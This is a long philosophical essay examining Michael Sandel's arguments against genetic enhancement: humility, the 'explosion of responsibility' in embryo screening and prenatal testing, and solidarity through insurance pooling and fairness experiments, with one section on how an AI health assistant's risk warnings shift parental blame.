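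Kahane argues that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness, the rejection of any limit on one's will. His example of wilfulness is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who knowingly rejects goodness. Mastery is different, because we can only master what is outside our will, and doing so usually makes us very aware of how it resists us. A violinist who has mastered a concerto has spent years learning the limits of her fingers. Parents who select for a child's welfare are also following a standard they did not make up. Kahane remarks that if they wanted to assert an arbitrary will, they would pick traits at random, imitating the natural lottery.

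But Kahane leaves out the parents who worry Sandel and May most. A father who wants a tennis champion for his own glory isn't choosing at random, and he may know how hard it is to produce one. His standard is his own ambition, not his daughter's good. Sandel's second premise is most convincing when applied to him. Nearly everyone, including defenders of enhancement, would agree that he has a vice, but many people who would like to choose their child's traits are nothing like him.

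### Does choosing make parents less humble?

Sandel's third premise is about cause and effect. He calls parenthood "a school for humility". Parents care deeply about their children but can't choose the kind they get, so they learn to put up with the unexpected and restrain their wish for control. He thinks this is valuable outside the family too. He fears that if parents became used to specifying traits, the result would be "a gated community writ large". In the debate, Sandel acknowledged he would have to show that routine trait selection would change how parents relate to their children in a way that undermined important goods.

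He cites no study showing this, and there seems to be none comparing parents who chose an embryo for its traits with parents who didn't. Studies of families who used IVF for infertility are a poor substitute, because those parents were trying to have any child, not a particular kind. A better test would follow couples who ranked their embryos by IQ and couples at the same clinics who didn't, and compare how they react when a child does badly at school. The couples who asked for a ranking might have been more controlling to begin with, so researchers would also need to measure both groups' attitudes before treatment.

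Kahane has no data either, but he predicts the opposite. IVF is demanding, unpleasant and uncertain, and he expects people who go through it for their child's sake to become more aware of what they can't control. Today's scores are weak, which gives him some support. Even if Nucleus Genomics is right about its model, a fair number of parents who implanted the top-ranked embryo would have done better with one picked at random. These parents might learn that they had little control over the outcome, but it is harder to say whether they would respond with humility or dissatisfaction.

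Silver described a *Harper's Magazine* poll that asked who should decide which genes a child gets. 70% of people said God, 16% said no one and 11% said the parents, but 75% said they would give their own child genes for greater resistance to disease. Silver thought that people reject the idea in the abstract and change their minds when they picture their own child. The poll suggests that someone can want a particular genetic advantage for a child without believing that parents are entitled to choose genes in general. It does not refute Sandel, who allows parents to prevent disease, and the respondents were only imagining the choice.

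The inference from parents to society has another weakness. Kahane points out that if parenthood were the main way to learn about a reality outside oneself, people without children would have a poor grasp of it, and religious traditions have not thought this about monks and nuns. He thinks natural science also teaches people about such a reality. Sandel can reply that far more people become parents than become scientists or nuns, so it would still matter if parenthood taught less humility, but it would not follow that society as a whole had lost it.

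### A pill for humility

In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) respond to Sandel by arguing that a person's openness to the unbidden depends partly on biology, and that neither evolution nor upbringing was directed at producing the ideal amount. They ask why, if we value humility so highly, we shouldn't use biology to increase it.

Their evidence concerns traits other than humility. In one experiment, people who took the antidepressant citalopram, which raises serotonin levels, were less likely to approve of harming one person to save several. The effect came from those who already had high empathic concern. Another study found that variants of a gene called COMT predicted how much people gave to a charity. None of this shows that a drug could make anyone humble, and reluctance to harm someone is quite different from humility.

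Still, Sandel has to choose between two arguments if such a drug is possible. If he objects to enhancement because it will make us less humble, a drug that restored our humility would remove his objection. If he thinks that wanting to redesign ourselves is bad in itself, he has to object to the drug as well, and perhaps also to a monk who fasts and prays to become humble. He could say that the monk is cultivating a capacity he already has, but someone who took the drug might be doing the same. He could also say that a pill is a worse means than prayer, but he has told parents that the difference between genetic and low-tech methods matters less than it seems, and it would be odd to rely on a similar difference here.

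Sandel could more easily reply that a drug might make parents meek without helping them understand that their children are not theirs to design. He wants their humility to come from understanding this truth. The reply seems right, although a drug might also calm an anxious father enough for him to notice it.

### Nothing outside our own will

Sandel's essay ends with the fear that mastery will "leave us with nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". His opposition had not softened by 2021, when he told Benjamin Balint in *An Interview with Michael Sandel* that he objected to "unbridled mastery and dominion" and to the belief that we are ultimately self-made.

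Taken literally, the fear can't come true. As Kahane points out, nobody can change the past or make two plus two equal five, and we can't even control tomorrow's weather. Other people also have wills of their own.

Kahane takes more seriously the fear that we might lose sight of these limits. A spoiled child who instantly gets whatever he wants still lives in a world he can't fully control, but he has stopped noticing this and throws a tantrum when he doesn't get his way. Kahane allows that modern technology could perhaps have a similar effect on adults, and says we should guard against it. He doesn't expect genetic selection to have this effect, because it is difficult and parents would feel the weight of responsibility for what they chose.

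Choosing a child's traits may not stay difficult. If it became easy, parents would meet much less resistance along the way, and Kahane would lose one of his reasons for confidence. Software that met people's wishes at once might be a likelier danger than any clinic. Kahane could still point to the child herself, since a father whose daughter hates tennis will learn something about the limits of his will, whatever genes he picked for her.

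A father who isn't paying attention may look at his daughter and see only how well his plan is going. He can still affirm the rest of the world, but in his dealings with her he sees little besides his own will, and Kahane's list of things that nobody can change doesn't help either of them. This version of Sandel's fear holds up best. It doesn't single out genetic engineering, since planning a child's tennis training before she is born could have the same effect, and a couple who chose their embryo from ten may never look at their child that way.

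## How responsibility grows when chance becomes choice

A father who has no interest in mastery and would love any daughter must still decide whether to accept when a clinic offers to rank his embryos. If he declines and she later develops a disease the ranking covered, he will know he could have used it. Sandel has such cases in mind when he writes that the real problem with enhancement is "the explosion, not the erosion, of responsibility". He fears that people will have too much to answer for, rather than that they will deserve too little credit. Parents will be responsible for "choosing, or failing to choose" the right traits, and athletes for acquiring or failing to acquire the talents that help their teams win. In his 2007 book, he adds the example of a basketball coach who can now blame a player for being out of position and may someday blame him for being too short.

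This argument covers people who refuse enhancement as well as people who buy it, and it doesn't depend on anyone being arrogant. But "responsible" has several meanings, and a new option does not increase every kind of responsibility equally.

### Cause, duty, blame and liability

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if it depended on what she did or didn't do. She has a duty if she ought to do something about it. Other people blame her when they hold the outcome against her, and she is legally liable if a court can punish her or make her pay for it. A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but deserves no blame, and an employer may have to pay for an accident that an employee caused.

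Parents' causal responsibility grows almost automatically once clinics can rank embryos. Parents have always passed on their genes, but before ranking, none of their decisions favored one combination over another. Now even declining the ranking is a decision that affects which child they have.

Their duties grow only where there is a good reason to take the option. Two carriers of cystic fibrosis may well have a duty to consider testing. It is much harder to see a duty to buy a few expected IQ points with a test that American fertility doctors advise clinics not to offer. Embryo selection also has an odd feature that weakens the complaint a child could make. A boy with a weak heart can't say that his parents should have implanted embryo six for his sake, because embryo six would have become somebody else. (Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.)

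People sometimes blame others unfairly, so blame can grow even where there is no duty. *On Being Genetically "Irresponsible"* argues that calling someone irresponsible attacks her character and moral competence, while accusing her of wrongdoing concerns only what she did. A mother who thought hard before declining a test may find it much more hurtful to be called irresponsible.

Legal liability grows only if lawmakers and judges allow it. In 1980 a California appeals court suggested that a severely impaired child might be able to sue parents who had continued the pregnancy knowing the child would be impaired. The state legislature ruled out such suits the following year, though no statute can stop other people from judging the parents.

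The athletes' case looks different because, as long as a sport bans a drug, athletes have a duty to stay off it, and liability falls on those who take it. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, athletes answer for any banned substance in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it. Those who refuse to dope mostly face pressure. Bioethics Today's *"Natural" Talents and Dedication* reports the options elite athletes described: compete clean and almost certainly lose, drop to a lower level, or dope like everyone else. Those options are cruel, but nobody is blaming the clean athlete. Sandel comes closer to showing such blame when he reports that players on some professional teams were criticized for "playing naked", meaning without stimulants. If a drug were safe and legal, taking it might even become a duty to the team, like turning up for practice.

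### Why more responsibility may not be a reason to refuse

None of this yet shows that having more responsibility is bad for anyone. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, tries to supply the missing steps on Sandel's behalf. She imagines a perfectly safe pill that doubles a person's intelligence, and gives him five premises:

1. Enhancing someone's capacities will probably make her responsible for more, in proportion to the enhancement.
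2. To that extent, she will have more desires to meet her responsibilities.
3. If those desires go unfulfilled, her life will go worse.
4. They are more likely to go unfulfilled than fulfilled.
5. If doing something will probably make a person's own life go worse, she should not do it, other things being equal.

The first four premises imply that the pill will probably make her life worse. Together with the fifth, they imply that she has a reason not to take it.

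Gordon accepts the third and fifth premises. In support of the first, she borrows an example from the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell. A man collapses on a railway platform, and the only bystander does not know how to perform CPR. She happens to take a CPR course at work that day, and on her way home another man collapses. Now she has to help, because she can. The same seems true if she has bought a phone app that times the chest compressions. But in a preliminary survey that Gordon cites, laypeople saw no obvious link between taking cognitive enhancers and being more responsible. Perhaps they felt that capacities from a pill or a device do not belong to the person. Gordon replies that a tool can count as part of someone's own mind if she relies on it as readily as on her memory, although philosophers dispute this.

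She also defends the second premise. A disillusioned chief executive may not care about the extra duties her shareholders have given her, but the argument requires only that people generally do.

Gordon thinks the argument fails at the fourth premise. An off-duty bomb-disposal expert who walks past a bomb has a responsibility that other pedestrians lack, but she has it because she can defuse the bomb. New capacities bring the means of meeting the responsibilities they create. If they didn't, we would also have a reason to get rid of abilities we already have, and hardly anyone thinks we should forget how to do CPR to have fewer duties. Gordon sees no sign in ordinary life that responsibilities grow exponentially and exceed our powers to meet them. An adult's duty to mow the lawn exceeds a child's by about as much as her ability does, and a person with nearly infinite responsibilities would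 presumably have nearly infinite powers too. Leaving desires out of the argument doesn't fix it, because Sandel would still have to show that enhanced people will probably fail to meet their responsibilities.

This reply works well for the bomb, where one skill brings one duty, but it is weaker when there are many duties. A doctor in an epidemic may be able to treat any patient in town but not all of them. Gordon can say that the doctor was still right to go to medical school. She was, but mostly because of the good she does for her patients. Her own life may be harder for it, which is all the fourth premise requires.

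The reply is also weaker for the parents Sandel describes. The pill improves a person's thinking, but an embryo ranking gives a couple a decision to make without making them better at deciding. If one embryo has a lower risk of breast cancer and another of schizophrenia, they must weigh the two with the same judgment they had before. Gordon's proportion between responsibility and power holds for new abilities, but the clinic has given these parents a new option instead.

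### How an option can harm someone who never wanted it

In "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against the natural assumption that an extra option can't hurt a sensible person, who can always ignore it. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, builds on Dworkin and on the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's cases, a union leader whose members refuse to let him accept a pay cut may get a better deal than a leader who is free to accept one, because management knows he can't give way. In a case of Dworkin's, a night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe. If he could, opening it at gunpoint would be the right choice, but he would rather not have that option, because it makes him worth robbing.

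Velleman adds the case of a dinner invitation. The person invited can accept or refuse, but he can no longer stay away without refusing. Going might be better than refusing, even though it would have been best not to be invited.

Velleman's main subject is euthanasia. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that patients never choose wrongly. Even so, a patient who may legally choose death can no longer stay alive by default. Other people, including relatives who bear the cost of her care, will see her survival as her own doing and may expect her to justify it. She may then rationally choose to die, although she would have been better off without the choice. Velleman compares this to dueling in a society obsessed with honor, where a man accepts a challenge only because refusing would disgrace him. He denies that withholding such an option is paternalistic, because the harm comes from the offer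 and not from any mistake by the patient.

Annegarn, in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, applies Dworkin's reasons to parents who don't want to enhance their child. They have to take time over the decision and worry about it, even if they say no. They become responsible for the result because, as Dworkin puts it, "my failure to choose now counts against me". Relatives can pressure them. The old way of having children also changes its meaning, much as the possibility of divorce changed the meaning of marriage, even for couples who would never divorce. Parents could ask the clinic to draw lots among their embryos to avoid all this, but that would also be a choice.

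Annegarn's conclusion that the availability of enhancement doesn't increase parents' autonomy, even if it seems to, is too sweeping. A couple at risk of passing on Huntington's disease gain a choice they may badly want, even if the same choice burdens others. Velleman himself accepts some harmful options, such as the right to refuse treatment. Without that right, doctors could drug patients or cut them open against their will, but it forces some patients to decide whether to go on living. *Do we have too much choice* defends the more optimistic view that the arguments for capping choice all fail. One can accept Dworkin's examples without wanting a cap, and ask instead who is offered a choice and how.

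### Do people blame parents who decline a test?

Dworkin and Velleman predict that people will blame those who refuse. Prenatal screening for Down syndrome provides a way to check this, because doctors have offered it for decades. In *Attributions for disability* (Marteau and Drake, 1995), pregnant women, members of the public, geneticists and obstetricians in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom each read one of two short stories. In both stories a mother gives birth to a child with Down syndrome, but in one she has declined a test, and in the other the hospital never offered it. Participants then rated how much control she had and how far she and the health professionals were to blame.

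In all three countries and all four groups, the mother's screening history influenced these judgments more than anything else. People thought the mother who had declined screening had been able to control the outcome, and they partly blamed her for it. The geneticists and obstetricians did too, although they presumably knew that a woman may have good reasons to decline.

Each participant read only one story, so nobody directly compared the two mothers. But the questionnaire's questions about blame may have prompted judgments that people would not have made otherwise. Marteau and Drake wanted someone to repeat the study using people's spontaneous remarks.

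Newer evidence from the Netherlands is more reassuring about the pressure pregnant women themselves feel. Van der Meij, Njio and colleagues (2021), in *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, surveyed 751 pregnant women after counseling about an accurate blood test that carries no risk of miscarriage. Among those who meant to decline screening, 15% felt pressure from society to accept it and 68% did not. Among those who wanted screening, 7% felt pressure to refuse it. More than 60% of each group disagreed that people judge parents for having a child with Down syndrome.

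The sample was not typical, since about 80% of the women intended to have screening, compared with a national uptake of 46% in 2018, and highly educated women were overrepresented. The Dutch system is also unusually careful. Counselors first ask a woman whether she wants to hear about screening and explain it only if she says yes. Velleman doubts that this sort of question helps much, because asking someone whether he'd like an invitation is nearly as awkward as inviting him. The low level of pressure suggests he may be too pessimistic about clinics, though a fee of about €175 could also have made it easier to say no. In a Canadian survey that van der Meij and colleagues cite, 24% of pregnant women expected at least some pressure from society.

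These women had not yet given birth, whereas the judgments that Marteau and Drake studied come afterward. Parents who have been through it give less reassuring accounts. In focus groups for *What Do Parents of Children with Down Syndrome Think about Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, some parents said people had judged them for not screening, even when only a less accurate test was available. Many expected the new test to make screening more normal and Down syndrome less accepted. In *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals*, some autistic people and parents of autistic children, who already know something about prejudice, similarly feared that genetic testing would increase prejudice and blame.

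Parents can be blamed even for what they didn't choose, however. *Whispers of Resilience*, a study of mothers of children with Down syndrome in Quetta, Pakistan, found that nobody had warned them of the risk. Many still faced stigma as though they were responsible, and some were told that God had cursed them. A neonatologist interviewed for *Experiences of caregivers and healthcare providers regarding health services for children*, a study in Karachi, described husbands who thought their wives had done something to cause the child's condition and wives who blamed an eclipse. Sandel assumes that chance protects parents from blame, but it can do so only where people believe the outcome was chance. Parents gained some protection when geneticists showed that Down syndrome usually results from a random error in cell division, but screening takes some of that protection away.

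Companies that sell embryo screening now have a commercial reason to make parents feel responsible. In the autumn of 2025, Nucleus Genomics advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have your best baby" and "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, imagines the dread of parents who learned from a poster that their toddler had already missed a chance to get ahead. He writes that people still planning a family may ask themselves, "Am I doing everything I should for the children I hope to have?" The campaign shows that Nucleus expects this worry to sell its product, but it doesn't show how many people have the worry.

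American opinion suggests that an IVF couple who decline to screen their embryos for disease would be likelier to meet with blame than a couple who conceive without IVF and never consider screening for IQ. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 adults for *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*. Of these, 77% approved of selecting embryos to avoid physical illness, but only 36% approved of selecting for behavioral traits. While 82% had at least a slight interest in screening if they were already going through IVF, only 30% would probably or definitely consider IVF just to get it. These figures are only indirect evidence about blame, since people can approve of a test without blaming those who skip it.

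### When an AI assistant predicts an illness

Embryo screening gives parents one large decision before birth, but software can keep giving them small ones for years. Suppose Ana's six-year-old daughter has a fever and a stomach ache on a Sunday evening. The family's AI assistant asks about her symptoms, puts the chance of appendicitis at 8%, and recommends going to the hospital that night. Without the assistant, Ana would have waited until morning, and few people would have blamed her if her daughter's appendix had burst overnight, because most children's stomach aches pass.

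Whether the warning gives her a duty depends on what going would prevent and what it would cost. American courts sometimes use a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone ought to take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. For Ana, the relevant probability is the amount by which going tonight lowers the risk of a burst appendix. Suppose that waiting until morning would raise that risk by 10 percentage points if the girl does have appendicitis. Then going tonight lowers it by 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008, or one in 125. Most parents would give up a night's sleep for that. If the assistant had put the chance of appendicitis at 0.1%, going would prevent a burst appendix only once in 10,000 such evenings, and Ana could reasonably stay at home.

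So a prediction can fairly add to a parent's blame if she has reason to trust it and can act on it without unbearable hardship. It should add none if the hospital is three hours away through snow and Ana has no car. She would know more, but she would be no more able to help than the bystander who never took the CPR course. On T. M. Scanlon's account in *Responsibility and the value of choice* (2013), a person who had a choice has less ground for complaint about the result because people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their choices. Ana has no such reason to want a choice between staying at home and making an impossible journey.

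Even an accurate warning can lead to unfair blame. When a warning correctly puts the risk of appendicitis at 8%, about ninety-two of every hundred parents who ignore it will have a child without appendicitis, and no one will ever ask them about it. The others took the same risk, but if things go badly they will have to explain why they ignored a warning that, unlike a grandmother's hunch, left a time-stamped record.

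The number of warnings matters as well. An assistant that tracked a child's sleep, meals and temperature might issue several a week. Each could be worth acting on, but together they could fill every evening, which would put Ana in the position of the doctor in the epidemic. Gordon's reply regains some force if the assistant can also do part of the work, such as calling a nurse or booking an appointment. The company could also set the assistant not to mention risks below some probability, but it would then be deciding which risks Ana never hears about, and it should answer for where it set the limit.

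Following a recommendation can move blame away from a parent. Suppose the assistant had put the chance of appendicitis at 0.5% and suggested water and bed, and the appendix burst that night. If the company sold the assistant for questions like this and Ana had no reason to doubt it, she did nothing wrong. The company is to blame if it never tested the assistant on young children. But Ana keeps some of the blame if she could see that her daughter couldn't stand up straight and didn't mention it, because she had evidence that the assistant lacked.

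A mother who follows the assistant's advice can point to it if things go wrong, but if she overrules it and stays at home, she has only her own judgment to defend her. Some parents will therefore follow advice they suspect is mistaken, which is bad for the child if they are right.

There may also be cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers of machines that learn can't fully predict what those machines will do, and so may lack the control needed to be fairly blamed. A bad outcome alone doesn't create a gap. If the 0.5% estimate was accurate, Ana's daughter was unlucky to be the one child in two hundred. If the company skipped a test it should have run, someone there is to blame, even if an outsider would struggle to find out who.

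A real gap in responsibility requires a more unusual case. Suppose the assistant's model had learned a false pattern that made it underrate pain in children with a rare arrangement of the gut. Careful testing could not have revealed this, and Ana had no way of knowing. Ana could ask a doctor who misjudged the same symptoms to explain herself and perhaps apologize, but no person made this mistake.

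The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, and even a careful manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect. But unless a member state chooses otherwise, the manufacturer is not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so someone in Ana's position might not be compensated. Even if she were compensated, she would have nobody to be angry with. Her daughter's illness would be close to what Sandel thought we were losing, a misfortune that is nobody's fault. Ana may well blame herself anyway, because she remembers typing in the question.

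## Solidarity and the natural lottery

If Ana's daughter spends a week in the hospital, an insurer will probably pay much of the bill with premiums from thousands of strangers whose children stayed well. They joined partly because none of them knew whose child would fall ill. Sandel thinks a great deal of sharing depends on chance in this way. In his 2004 essay for The Atlantic, he argues that people have more reason to share one another's fate when they are alive to "the chanced nature of our lot". Harry Brighouse, a philosopher who reviewed Sandel's later book for Crooked Timber, read solidarity as the value that matters most to him, ahead of humility and responsibility.

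Sandel makes two arguments about solidarity. The first, about insurance, is that self-interest alone leads people to pool their risks when they don't know their own. The second, about desert, is that successful people owe something to everyone else because their talents came to them by luck. If everyone could read everyone's genome, the ignorance behind the insurance argument would be gone, but talents would still be a matter of luck.

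### What a test does to an insurance pool

Imagine a thousand people who each face a 10% chance of losing $10,000 next year. About a hundred will lose the money, but nobody knows which hundred. If each person pays $1,000 into a pool, the resulting $1 million covers the expected losses. Then a new test shows that 100 of these people face a 55% risk and the other 900 a 5% risk. The expected number of losses is still a hundred (55 in the small group and 45 in the large one), but premiums that match each person's risk would now be $5,500 in the small group and $500 in the large one.

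| Group | Risk | Fair premium after the test | Premium in the shared pool | Effect of sharing, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 55% | $5,500 | $1,000 | saves $4,500 |
| 900 people | 5% | $500 | $1,000 | costs $500 |

An insurer who sees the results can charge high-risk customers $5,500 and low-risk customers $500. Sandel describes a different case, in which customers confident of good health leave the pool and premiums soar for everyone else. In the example, suppose the insurer keeps charging everyone $1,000 because only the customers know their results. On a standard economic model of caution, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a person with $20,000 and a 5% risk would pay at most about $680 for full cover, so at $1,000 she would go without insurance. Once all 900 low-risk customers have left, the insurer has to charge the remaining 100 people $5,500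 each.

Economists call this adverse selection. Friedman explains it with used cars in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*. Owners of good cars are less willing to sell at an average price than owners of bad ones, so buyers learn to assume that any car for sale is bad, and they offer less.

Before the test, all thousand people would have preferred to keep the pool. Each of them has one chance in ten of ending up with the high premium, so the average premium she can expect is

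0.1 × $5,500 + 0.9 × $500 = $1,000.

The pool charges exactly that amount with certainty, while the test makes the premium uncertain. Anyone cautious enough to buy insurance should dislike this. On the same model, each person would pay about $70 to stop the test from taking place. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that, in general, information that becomes public before people have insured can make everyone's prospects worse, because nobody can insure against something that is already known. A perfect test would be even worse, because it would identify the hundred people who were going to lose $10,000, and the only fair premium for them would be $10,000.

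Hirshleifer's result assumes that people can't use the information to prevent the loss. But a patient who learns from a test that she has high blood pressure can take pills. Friedman's preferred rule keeps both benefits by letting people buy insurance first and decide about the test afterward. A child born from a scored embryo can't buy insurance first, because a company tested her DNA before she was born. Unless someone insured her before that test or the law forbids insurers to use it, she starts life as one of the 100 or one of the 900.

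### Making everyone pay the same

A government can restore the pool by requiring everybody to buy cover at $1,000. Nobody can leave, so premiums don't spiral, and $450,000 a year moves from the 900 to the 100. The United States adopted parts of this solution. When Sandel wrote his essay, the Senate had recently voted to ban genetic discrimination in health insurance, and Congress enacted a ban in 2008. *Genetic Testing and Health Insurance* (Fox, 2007) argued that such a ban would cripple private insurers, and that the country should stop pricing health insurance by individual risk altogether. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has largely done that for people who buy their own health insurance. Insurers must accept them and may not charge the sick more, though they may still charge more for age and smoking. In most states, life insurers may still ask about genes.

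Compulsory pooling solves the economic problem, but one of the 900 may still ask why she should pay an extra $500 a year for somebody else's bad genes. She never agreed to do so, and telling her that she would have agreed before the test isn't enough. Sandel himself calls what insurance markets produce a "simulacrum of solidarity", since people can pool their risks without feeling any obligation to one another. A law that forces them to keep pooling doesn't create that feeling of obligation.

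Some writers think her complaint is fair. *Genetics, Insurance, and Social Justice* distinguishes solidaristic insurance from mutual insurance, in which people pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring. British life insurance is mutual and does not promise customers equal premiums. *Premium Justice* goes further and defends risk-based prices on egalitarian grounds. In its example, Charles has unluckier genes than David. Insuring the two men together creates a benefit worth $2,125, and neither has a better claim to it, because both are needed to create it. So a flat price that makes David subsidize Charles would be less just than charging each for his own risk.

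This may be a fair way to divide the gains from one contract, but Charles started out worse off than David through no fault of his own, and he will still be worse off after they divide the $2,125. Whether that matters depends on what people owe each other apart from the contract. The political scientist Deborah Stone gives one answer in *Health Insurance Reform* (2011). In social insurance, as she describes it, a community decides in advance which needs deserve help and guarantees to meet them. On this view, the woman with the good test result should pay because other people's illness is a need, whether or not she might ever share it. People already accept this in many places. A British taxpayer who knows she doesn't carry the gene for Huntington's disease still pays for the hospital care of those who do.

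### What the talented owe

The desert argument has a moral half and a psychological half:

1. People succeed largely because of talents they have by luck.
2. Nobody is entitled to the full market reward for something she has by luck.
3. So successful people owe some of their reward to those who, through no fault of their own, lack comparable gifts.
4. People who remember that their talents are luck are more willing to share.
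5. Genetic control would make them forget it.

Sandel took much of the moral half from Rawls, who argued that nobody deserves her place in the distribution of natural talents, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a person's family. But before concluding that the lucky owe anything to others, Rawls asked which rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. He thought they would permit inequalities only where these helped the worst-off. A surgeon could earn more than a hospital porter, for example, if the higher pay brought better care to people who would otherwise go without.

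Rawls's veil of ignorance is an imaginary version of the insurance pool before genetic testing. A woman who knows her whole genome can still ask what she would have agreed to if she didn't. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about unwanted choices) made the link explicit in 1981, when he proposed taxing people according to the insurance they would have bought against lacking talent. If either Rawls or Dworkin is right, justice can require people to share even when everyone knows their own risks. Sandel points out that Rawls even favored some eugenics, because he thought it "in the interest of each to have greater natural assets".

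The second premise is the most disputed. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can be entitled to things they did nothing to deserve. Nobody deserves two working kidneys, yet few of us think that a stranger with none may take one. Sandel pressed a related point against Rawls in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). Even if I don't deserve my talents, it doesn't follow that society has a claim to them, unless its members already belong together in some way. Sandel's later talk of gifts "for which we are indebted" seems to supply that tie, but as discussed earlier, nobody can say whom we are indebted to.

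The fifth step conflicts with the earlier point that a child does nothing to earn a chosen talent. Brighouse accepts this and offers Sandel a better version of the step, in which people come to see others' lack of talent as somebody's responsibility, rather than their own talents as their own achievement. A taxpayer might then resent paying for a slow learner whose parents had turned down a test. That danger is real, but the resentment would be mistaken, because the child didn't make the decision.

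### Merit without engineering

In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), Sandel attacked the belief that people at the top of society have earned their place. Hofmann, in *Living Good Lives within Market Economies*, breaks this belief into three premises: our success depends entirely on our own doing; if it does, everybody gets what they deserve; and if everybody gets what they deserve, society is just. Sandel rejects the first premise because teachers, families and luck also help people succeed. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, an interview published by Sapir, he told the columnist Bret Stephens that the ideal of meritocracy is faulty and that society has also failed to live up to it.

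The meritocratic ideal could be cruel even if society lived up to it. The political theorist John Schaar made this point in 1967, according to Tom De Luca's essay in Commonweal, *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (2026). Someone who loses a fair race can't blame the organizers for rigging it, only herself. Sandel thinks this has already happened to Americans without a college degree. He calls graduates' contempt for everyone else "the last acceptable prejudice", and thinks Donald Trump benefited from the humiliation it caused. His remedies include a lottery for places at elite universities and greater respect for work that doesn't require a degree.

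*The Tyranny of Merit* fits awkwardly with Sandel's argument against enhancement. In 2004, he wrote that a lively awareness that talent depends on chance saves a meritocratic society from the "smug assumption" that the rich deserve to be rich. By 2020, he believed that America had accepted that assumption, even though the natural lottery still distributed talents. In 2007, Brighouse had found it puzzling that Sandel didn't acknowledge the other social forces weakening solidarity. The book describes some of them at length, which makes genetics look like a smaller part of the problem. Enhancement could still make matters worse, but leaving talent to chance doesn't guarantee that talented people will feel grateful for their luck.

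### What people do when they know it was luck

Economists have tested whether people share more when they know that luck caused an inequality. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited about a thousand people each in the United States and Norway. Each participant decided how to divide money between two real workers from an online labor market, and had nothing to gain from the decision. One worker would receive a $6 bonus and the other nothing, unless the participant moved some of the money. In one version, a lottery had decided who got the bonus. In another, the bonus went to the worker who had done better at the task. In a third, a lottery had again decided, but redistributing the bonus left less money in total.

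Participants in both countries accepted much more inequality when it came from performance than from luck, and Americans accepted more than Norwegians. Because each participant saw only one version, Almås and colleagues compared groups to estimate how common each view of fairness was. About 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians let the lottery winner keep everything. About 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians split the money equally even when one worker had performed better. The largest group in both countries, about 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians, evened out inequality caused by luck but let the better performer keep more.

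Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that the researchers later used the method in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, with Norway and China at opposite ends. The study, *Fairness Across the World*, had more than 65,000 participants and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Across the world, people cared much more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it, but they disagreed about luck. The view that luck should be evened out and performance rewarded is most common in the West. In many other countries, a good number of people either leave both kinds of inequality alone or even out both.

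So Sandel is right that many people share more when they think luck made the difference. Chicago Policy Review's *The Tolerance of American Inequality* (2020) concluded from this that supporters of redistribution should present it as a correction for bad luck. That would do little to persuade the Americans who let a lottery winner keep everything. Grimalda and Farina ran an experiment in the United States, Italy, Germany and Norway and found that Americans reward individual merit no more than the others do. But Americans and Italians were more overconfident, which lowered their demand for redistribution when they didn't yet know how well they would do. Their overconfidence is closer to the smugness Sandel describes.

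However, the experiments also create a difficulty for him. The worker who did better at the task may simply have been quicker by nature, so her bonus may have come from the natural lottery. Most participants still let her keep more of it. Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden tested this more directly in 2010, in an experiment where earnings depended on how long people worked, how productive they were and the price of their work. Most participants evened out differences due to price, which nobody controlled, but not those due to productivity, which people control only in part. People seem to share winnings readily when they can see the lottery, but to treat talent as part of the person who has it. If so, parents who choose talents would remove a reason for sharing that most people don't act on now.

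People may share more with the unlucky when they are unsure whether luck caused an inequality than when they believe it did. Mollerstrom, Cappelen and colleagues, in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, left participants unsure whether luck or performance had caused an inequality between two workers. A majority of those who normally reward performance moved strongly toward equal shares. They preferred giving both workers something to risking leaving a deserving one with nothing. It is rarely clear how much of a person's income is due to luck, so this doubt may support a good deal of redistribution. Claims to measure merit precisely could weaken that support, even if the measurements are wrong.

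Rich people may most need reminding that success depends partly on luck. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, report that people in richer countries hold more meritocratic views, as do richer people within countries. Yet the 60-country study found that people worldwide believe luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. Sandel's worry about the self-made man therefore seems to apply to a fairly small and prosperous part of the world.

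### Enhancement for the worst-off

Sandel also tends to picture enhancement as widening the gap between people. Brighouse asks us to imagine raising the IQs of people in the lower part of the distribution without raising anyone else's. This might reduce solidarity somewhat, but he thinks the benefit to them would be worth it. In the comments under Brighouse's review, the philosopher Thomas Hurka asked why we shouldn't also leave broken bones untreated, since people limping through no fault of their own would surely give a population a stronger sense of the role of luck. Hurka added an old example of Jonathan Glover's, that genetic engineering would increase solidarity if it could make people more compassionate.

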